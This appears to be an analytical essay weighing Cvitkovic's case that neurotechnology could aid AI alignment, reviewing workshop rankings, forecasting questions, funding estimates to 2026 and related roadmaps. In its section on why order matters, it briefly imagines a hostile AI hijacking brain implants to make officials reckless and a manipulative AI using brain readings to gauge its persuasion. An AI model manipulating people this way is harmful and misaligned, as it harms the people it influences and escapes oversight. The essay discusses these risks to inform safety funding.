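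One commenter on the LessWrong post thought that even if a prototype worked in chimpanzees, ethical reviews and studies would take 15 years to clear it for humans. Another had left a neuroscience PhD partly because academia put so many obstacles in front of research on enhancing healthy people. This commenter expected substantial enhancement in 50 to 75 years, and thought that working to delay dangerous AI would gain more time than working to speed up the science. Both were discussing how to make people more intelligent, which is much harder than measuring brain activity, so their figures are too pessimistic for a scanner. But the obstacles they describe apply to any implant meant for healthy volunteers.

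A third commenter argued that advanced AI could quickly develop whole-brain emulation by itself. That may be right, but it doesn't help Cvitkovic much, because people would already have to trust the AI that did the work. It would help if developers kept control of a fairly capable system and paused long enough to use it on brain research.

A commenter on the 2023 workshop proposed roughly this order: build AI research tools first and leave neurotechnology until later. That makes sense for analysis, but less sense for slow physical work such as recruiting volunteers and recording their brains, because later AI can reanalyse an old recording but can't go back and make one.

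### What sixteen specialists thought

*Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes the only organised attempt in this literature to compare the approaches. In two hours, the 16 participants sorted their ideas into six groups:

- using BCIs to extract human knowledge
- enhancing people generally
- studying how people form values
- "cyborgism", or interleaving human and AI thinking
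- whole-brain emulation
- using BCIs to produce a reward signal for training AI

They then ranked the groups by feasibility, development time and impact on alignment. The approaches they thought would help most were also the least feasible and the slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception, since they rated it slow and difficult but did not expect a correspondingly large impact. According to the write-up, hardware tends to develop more slowly than software, and the most useful neurotechnologies might not be ready before AI reaches human-level generality.

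These rankings are weak evidence. Participants chose which breakout room to join, and each room ranked the groups on one variable, so each ranking reflects the opinions of a few people. Nobody joined the room for cost, so the organisers filled in that ranking themselves. With only six groups, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, but the write-up reports only the direction of the trends.

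The definitions also made the approaches look better than they are. Participants ranked development time assuming that the neuroscience would go very well, and feasibility assuming that good enough devices already existed. Each ranking therefore left out an unsolved problem, and a real project would face both.

A reader who was attending a later workshop suggested training AI on crude signals of fear or disgust from many people, which would be much quicker. These signals might be more trustworthy than the feedback from other AI systems that companies already use in training, and simple EEG or a smartwatch that measures sweat might be enough to collect them. Researchers could test this with existing equipment. It's a long way from reading moral deliberation in the brain, and it may add nothing to asking people what they think, but it's one of the few ideas in this area that could give researchers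 results before 2029.

### Two questions for forecasters

Cvitkovic found only two expert surveys on BCIs, and thought their questions were too vague to be useful. He proposed more specific questions, and the answers to two of them would show whether the field is moving fast enough.

The first question is when a BCI will transfer information faster than typing and speech. The usual measure is bits per second, which takes account of speed, the number of options and the error rate. Someone who picks one of 26 letters every second with 95 per cent accuracy transfers about 4.2 bits a second. Words per minute are easier to compare with typing and speech. Ordinary typing is about 50 words a minute and conversation about 150. In 2023, teams at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, reported speech implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, though both got about a quarter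 of the words wrong when using a large vocabulary. Later implants have made far fewer errors. BCIs have arguably passed typing, but none appears to have reached the speed of conversation.

Progress on speech implants is weak evidence that neurotechnology will help with alignment. These implants decode words that a person is trying to say. This helps people who can't speak, but it gives AI developers the same kind of information they could get by recording speech with a microphone.

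The second question, which is much closer to what Cvitkovic wants, is when a neuroimaging system will predict a person's moral judgments between two options, before the person makes them, with over 90 per cent accuracy. Nobody appears to have published such a result. In the comments on *Neurotechnology is critical for AI alignment*, the reader who had championed neuroscience since about 2010 recalls predicting that researchers would have a tentative, brain-based draft of human-friendly values before AI got close to human level, but now calls this "a path not taken".

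Passing the 90 per cent mark would also be weaker evidence than it seems. If the two answers are equally likely, a prediction with 90 per cent accuracy carries 1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.53 bits of information. If nine people in ten condemn an act, a program that always predicts "wrong" gets 90 per cent without any brain data. Language models can already predict moral judgments well from text alone. Danica Dillion and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. A fairer test would give one model the scene and the person's past answers, give a second model the brain recording as well, and count how many more judgments the second one gets right.

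## Whether the field is neglected and what to fund first

Cvitkovic thinks extra funding for neurotechnology would make a difference. He says neuroscience has plenty of money, but almost nobody spends it with the aim of building the safest and most useful tools first.

### Where the money was in 2022

In *Cause Area*, Cvitkovic estimates that the world spends $20 billion a year on neuroscience, give or take 25 per cent, and $4 billion a year on non-drug tools for the brain and spinal cord, give or take 50 per cent.

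The funders he lists spend roughly $6 billion to $12 billion a year in total, short of his $20 billion estimate. The biggest is the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, at $5 billion to $10 billion. Most of the others, such as the Allen Institute and the European Research Council, spend around $100 million each. The rest of the $20 billion is presumably an allowance for governments he left out. He also calls the $20 billion a lower bound, which is hard to reconcile with his saying that it could be 25 per cent too high.

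The $4 billion has four parts. He states the first two amounts, and his totals imply the others.

| Source of money | Basis for the estimate | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Budget of the BRAIN Initiative, a federal programme for brain research tools | $0.4 billion |
| Non-profits | About double the budget of Janelia, a research campus that builds such tools | $0.3 billion |
| China and others | Chinese spending of hundreds of millions to billions | About $1.3 billion |
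| Companies | $0.85 billion raised in the last quarter of 2021 | About $2 billion |

More than four-fifths of the total therefore depends on a vague figure for China and a single quarter of investment data, and Cvitkovic says he is unsure of the quality of the investment data. If companies had raised money at that rate all year, the total would have been $5.4 billion, so he was right to call $4 billion conservative.

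He also describes the $4 billion as part of the $20 billion, which would make it a fifth. But the $20 billion leaves out company spending. With that removed from the $4 billion too, tools get about $2 billion of the $20 billion, or a tenth. That fits his impression that most neuroscientists use existing tools to explore the brain and few build new ones. It also gives some support to his view that tools are the bottleneck, although a small share doesn't prove that a larger one would be a better use of the money.

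Even the low end of Cvitkovic's range, $2 billion a year, is a lot of money, so the field isn't neglected if neglect means a lack of funds.

### Neglect of purpose

Cvitkovic looked for anyone whose stated goal was differential neurotechnology development and found only Neuralink, which says it wants to merge humans with AI partly for safety reasons. Neuralink had raised $363 million in its first six years. Open Philanthropy had given about $6 million to Ed Boyden's laboratory, which invents tools for neuroscience, but apparently for other reasons. The NIH weighs risks against benefits when it picks projects, but mostly those to patients.

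Stated goals are a poor test of whether a project belongs to the field. Neuralink passes because of its mission statement, although Cvitkovic says people dispute what "merging" means and whether it would do any good. A team that builds an excellent brain scanner to treat depression fails, even if its scanner would record moral judgments as well as one funded by a safety donor.

A developer's purpose matters when it changes what they build. A company that sells medical devices has little reason to recruit healthy volunteers, collect a large set of brain recordings of moral judgments, or leave out a stimulation feature that patients would pay for. Those gaps will probably remain however much investors put into the field, so Cvitkovic is right that there is neglect, though it is much narrower than the whole of neurotechnology.

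### Why the order matters

Cvitkovic cares about the order in which neurotechnologies are invented because some could make AI more dangerous. A device that alters brain activity would give a hostile AI a new way to influence people. His example is an implant that government officials use to control their impulses. An AI that took it over could make them more reckless or vengeful, and so escalate a conflict.

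Tools that only sense brain activity avoid most of this risk, and they are enough for recording moral judgments or measuring wellbeing. A manipulative AI could still use the readings to check whether its persuasion was working, though Cvitkovic adds that an AI clever enough to do that might not need the help. In a Lisbon talk published by Protocol Labs, he also said he wouldn't want authoritarian governments to have perfect lie detectors. Yet his own scheme for screening buyers of AI hardware requires accurate lie detection, which needs only a sensor.

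"Sensing first" is a sensible rule, but it may be hard to follow. Ultrasound can both image the brain and change its activity, and engineers are already putting both functions into one device. Cvitkovic's company makes an implant that records and modulates. That may be the right design for a severely ill patient, but it belongs to the riskier class by his own reasoning.

Cvitkovic expects most harms to grow only as fast as people adopt the devices, because no neurotechnology he can foresee acts by itself or spreads from person to person. Regulators would therefore have years to notice. This is less reassuring if the first users are powerful people, as in his example.

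The other danger is that discoveries about the brain could speed up AI. Some of deep learning's early ideas came from simple models of neurons, and a better understanding of how the brain learns might supply more. Cvitkovic hopes the findings would help safe AI more than dangerous AI, but admits it isn't clear how anyone could be confident of this in advance.

Michael Bain and Allan McCay also worry about who would build the AI. McCay (2026) summarises their argument in *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* Better neurotechnology produces more brain data, which helps neuroscientists build better models of the brain. AI developers use those models to make systems that learn from fewer examples and use less energy. Advanced AI then becomes cheap enough for many more companies and countries to build, and regulators have too many developers to watch.

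The argument is plausible because the brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from far less text than a language model does. But each step could fail. Neuroscientists have known a good deal about single neurons for decades, and AI built from more realistic neurons hasn't worked better. McCay cites a 2026 experiment in which Short and colleagues improved a language model's performance by using a person's EEG to adjust how much weight the model gave to different words. The experiment shows that brain signals can help an AI, but it used a live signal from old-fashioned scalp electrodes, so it provides little evidence about whether a theory of the brain would make AI cheaper. There could also be a benefit, since a less concentrated industry might find it harder to lobby against regulation.

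Brain research would be most likely to accelerate AI if transformative AI is late, which is also when Cvitkovic's tools would be ready in time to help. If transformative AI arrives before the tools do, the tools can't speed it up. A late arrival may mean that AI developers are stuck because they need a new idea, and the brain is an obvious place to look for one.

### What he would pay for

Cvitkovic gave these prices in 2022:

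| Project | Price |
|---|---|
| Forecasting and research on cost-effectiveness | Under $100,000 at first |
| A workshop to plan experiments on alignment hypotheses | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Open-source software | $100,000 to a few million dollars per project |
| Recruiting volunteers | No separate price; a similar effort received $3 million from one funder |
| Setting up a patent pool | Under $100,000 |
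| Focused research organizations | Tens of millions of dollars over about five years |

Cvitkovic puts the research first because he couldn't say how cost-effective any of the rest would be. He lists that as an open question, along with whether neurotechnology would make AI safer on balance. Such large doubts are unusual in a funding proposal, and they are a good argument for spending $100,000 before spending $10 million.

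The workshop would bring together AI safety researchers, consciousness researchers and people who build neurotechnology. Cvitkovic suggests they plan tests of hypotheses from Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes thinks human drives, including social instincts such as compassion, depend on innate circuits deep in the brain, and that an AI might be given something similar. The meeting described in *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* came close to what Cvitkovic wants, but it only ranked broad approaches. He wants a concrete experimental plan, followed by funding to carry it out.

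Healthy volunteers are scarce, so Cvitkovic wants a service that recruits them. His model is 1Day Sooner, which recruits healthy people for vaccine trials that deliberately expose them to a disease. This looks like one of the best items on his list, because medical companies are unlikely to set one up.

A patent pool lets several owners license their patents together on agreed terms. Cvitkovic says that large companies have bought patents from smaller competitors and then shelved them, and that a pool gets harder to start once one company dominates. Setting up a pool would cost less than $100,000, but that money wouldn't persuade anyone to join, and the owners of the most valuable patents have the least reason to.

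Nearly all the money would go to the last item, focused research organizations, which are non-profit teams funded for a fixed term to build one scientific tool or dataset. Cvitkovic wrote that three of them had founding teams ready to start. His former employer, Convergent Research, pioneered the model, and his own company works in the same field, so he has a stake in this advice. The three proposals were private, so only potential funders could check his judgment.

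Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was mildly encouraging. Smith announced in *Cause Exploration Prizes* that Cvitkovic's entry was one of 20 honourable mentions among more than 150 submissions. It won $500, while the top prize was $25,000 and every good-faith entry was due $200 for taking part. Smith cautioned that an award didn't mean Open Philanthropy agreed with an entry's claims. Most of the other winners were about health, poverty or animals, so the result is weak evidence of what the judges thought of neurotechnology as a way to make AI safe.

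### Start from the safety problem, or leave it to AI

The most developed alternative to his list is a 2024 roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Cvitkovic starts from tools and asks what they could do for alignment. The roadmap starts from safety problems, such as AI systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs or misread what people want, and works back to the neuroscience that might help. It covers seven proposals:

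- copying how the brain represents what it senses
- simulating a brain together with its body
- simulating a brain in biophysical detail
- building AI on models of human thinking
- fine-tuning AI on brain recordings
- working out what goals the brain's own learning pursues
- using the methods of neuroscience to look inside AI systems

For each proposal, Mineault and colleagues specify the idea, ask which risk it would reduce, work out what recordings and how much data it needs, and recommend research. They prefer ideas that improve safety without making AI much more capable, which addresses part of Cvitkovic's worry about speeding up AI. But some of the proposals fit that preference badly. An AI that copes with unfamiliar situations as well as a person does would be safer in some ways, but also much more useful to anyone who wanted to build a powerful system.

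Their method is a better way to choose tools. A donor can compare the data a proposal needs with what current instruments can record, and pay for a new instrument only when there's a gap. Some of the work needs no new instrument, because their definition of neuroscience includes EEG, fMRI and purely behavioural studies. Researchers can also look inside AI systems now, without a brain scanner. But the proposals closest to Cvitkovic's main idea, fine-tuning on brain data and inferring the brain's goals, depend heavily on the quality of the recordings.

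Wen's guide for engineers, *Differential Neurotechnology Development* (2024), repeats most of Cvitkovic's priorities but suggests that it may be better to align transformative AI first. Such an AI could speed up science and technology, including neurotechnology, and if it were aligned, what it built would benefit people.

This is a strong argument against hurrying to cure depression or improve memory with neurotechnology for the sake of the long-term future. Patients would still benefit from earlier treatments, but the larger gains could wait. The argument is much weaker against the tools Cvitkovic wants for alignment, because it assumes that someone can align the AI without them. But Cvitkovic hasn't shown that these tools are necessary, and a donor who thinks other methods have a good chance should probably follow Wen and fund those methods first.

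### What funders have done since

Investors have put a lot of money into BCIs. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) reports that 31 companies had raised $4.32 billion, including commitments, by late November 2026. The rounds it dates to 2026 total about $1.8 billion, close to the annual total that Cvitkovic's estimate implied for the whole commercial sector. Neuralink alone has raised $973 million since he wrote. Qian's *成立半年融资近6亿元，超声脑机接口能否“弯道超车* (2026) reports 36 deals in China worth more than 5 billion yuan (over $700 million) in the first half of the year.

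American public funding has been much less steady. The BRAIN Initiative's budget peaked at $680 million in 2023, The Transmitter reports. For fiscal 2026 it was $429 million, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). Of that, $234 million came from the NIH's regular budget and $195 million from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law whose funding for the programme ended with that fiscal year. In a letter to Congress, 150 organisations asked for $468 million for the following year, double the regular amount. Without an increase in the regular budget, the programme would shrink to about a third of its peak. By comparison, Science Corporation, which makes a retinal implant, raised $400 million in a single round in November 2026.

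Few of the people spending this money say they are doing it for AI safety. Forest Neurotech comes closest to the kind of project Cvitkovic wanted. In *Cause Area*, he thanks its co-founder Sumner Norman, whose calculation about electrodes appears above. Convergent Research's staff profile *Sumner Norman* describes Forest as a focused research organization founded in 2023 to develop ultrasound BCIs. Forest may have been one of the three teams Cvitkovic had in mind, but this can't be confirmed because the proposals are secret. A press release on Business Wire lists its aims as a research platform and treatments for conditions such as seizures and severe depression, and doesn't mention AI safety. Forest's device is meant to modulate the brain as well as sense it.

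Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA (2025), is funding research behind a National Health Service trial to test whether that device is safe and tolerable. ARIA has a separate programme on AI safety, but presents its neurotechnology work as a way to treat brain disorders.

Norman has since co-founded Merge Labs with Tyson Aflalo, whom Cvitkovic also thanks, and with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, among others. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* reports that the company raised $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI and other investors. *Merge Labs* (Chowdhry, 2026) quotes the company's mission, which is to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience" by bridging biological and artificial intelligence. This mission resembles Neuralink's talk of merging, but has no stated safety aim.

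The Foresight Institute is the clearest exception. It lists both secure AI and neurotechnology among its focus areas, and has offered grants specifically for neurotechnology and brain emulation that might make AI safer. The grants come from a budget of at most a few million dollars a year, which also covers other safety work. Three of the roadmap's authors, including its two lead authors, work at the Amaranth Foundation, and they wrote it partly to advise funders of AI safety. AE Studio, a software company that Cvitkovic had suggested funding, built an open-source kit that lets programmers simulate neurotechnology without specialist training, and describes it in its essay on AI risk, *AGI Is Probably What Will Kill You*.

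The Astera Institute, a non-profit, is harder to classify. It has backed Obelisk, a project that tries to build general AI using principles from neuroscience. Whatever its effect on safety, the project also tries to use knowledge of the brain to make AI more capable, which is the use of neuroscience that worried Cvitkovic.

So Neuralink is no longer the only effort with a safety aim, but the newer ones are tiny compared with the commercial field. Investors have started to fund the kind of scanner Cvitkovic wanted. Constantin (2026) reports in *The pieces are finally in place* that Bridge Neurotech has raised $13.5 million to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery. The Chinese company Gestala, which Qian says has raised 570 million yuan, is also developing non-surgical ultrasound devices. It plans to start with chronic pain and to move from hospitals to homes and then to consumer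 electronics.

This changes what a safety donor should fund first. In 2022 there was a reasonable case for paying tens of millions of dollars to get an ultrasound device built. Now a donor with $1 million would probably do better to pay for experiments on moral judgment and for healthy volunteers to take part in them, using existing scanners at first and new ones as they appear. The main obstacle may be access to prototypes and users' brain data, which companies usually guard. The donor should negotiate for both early, while the companies still need money and people to test their devices.
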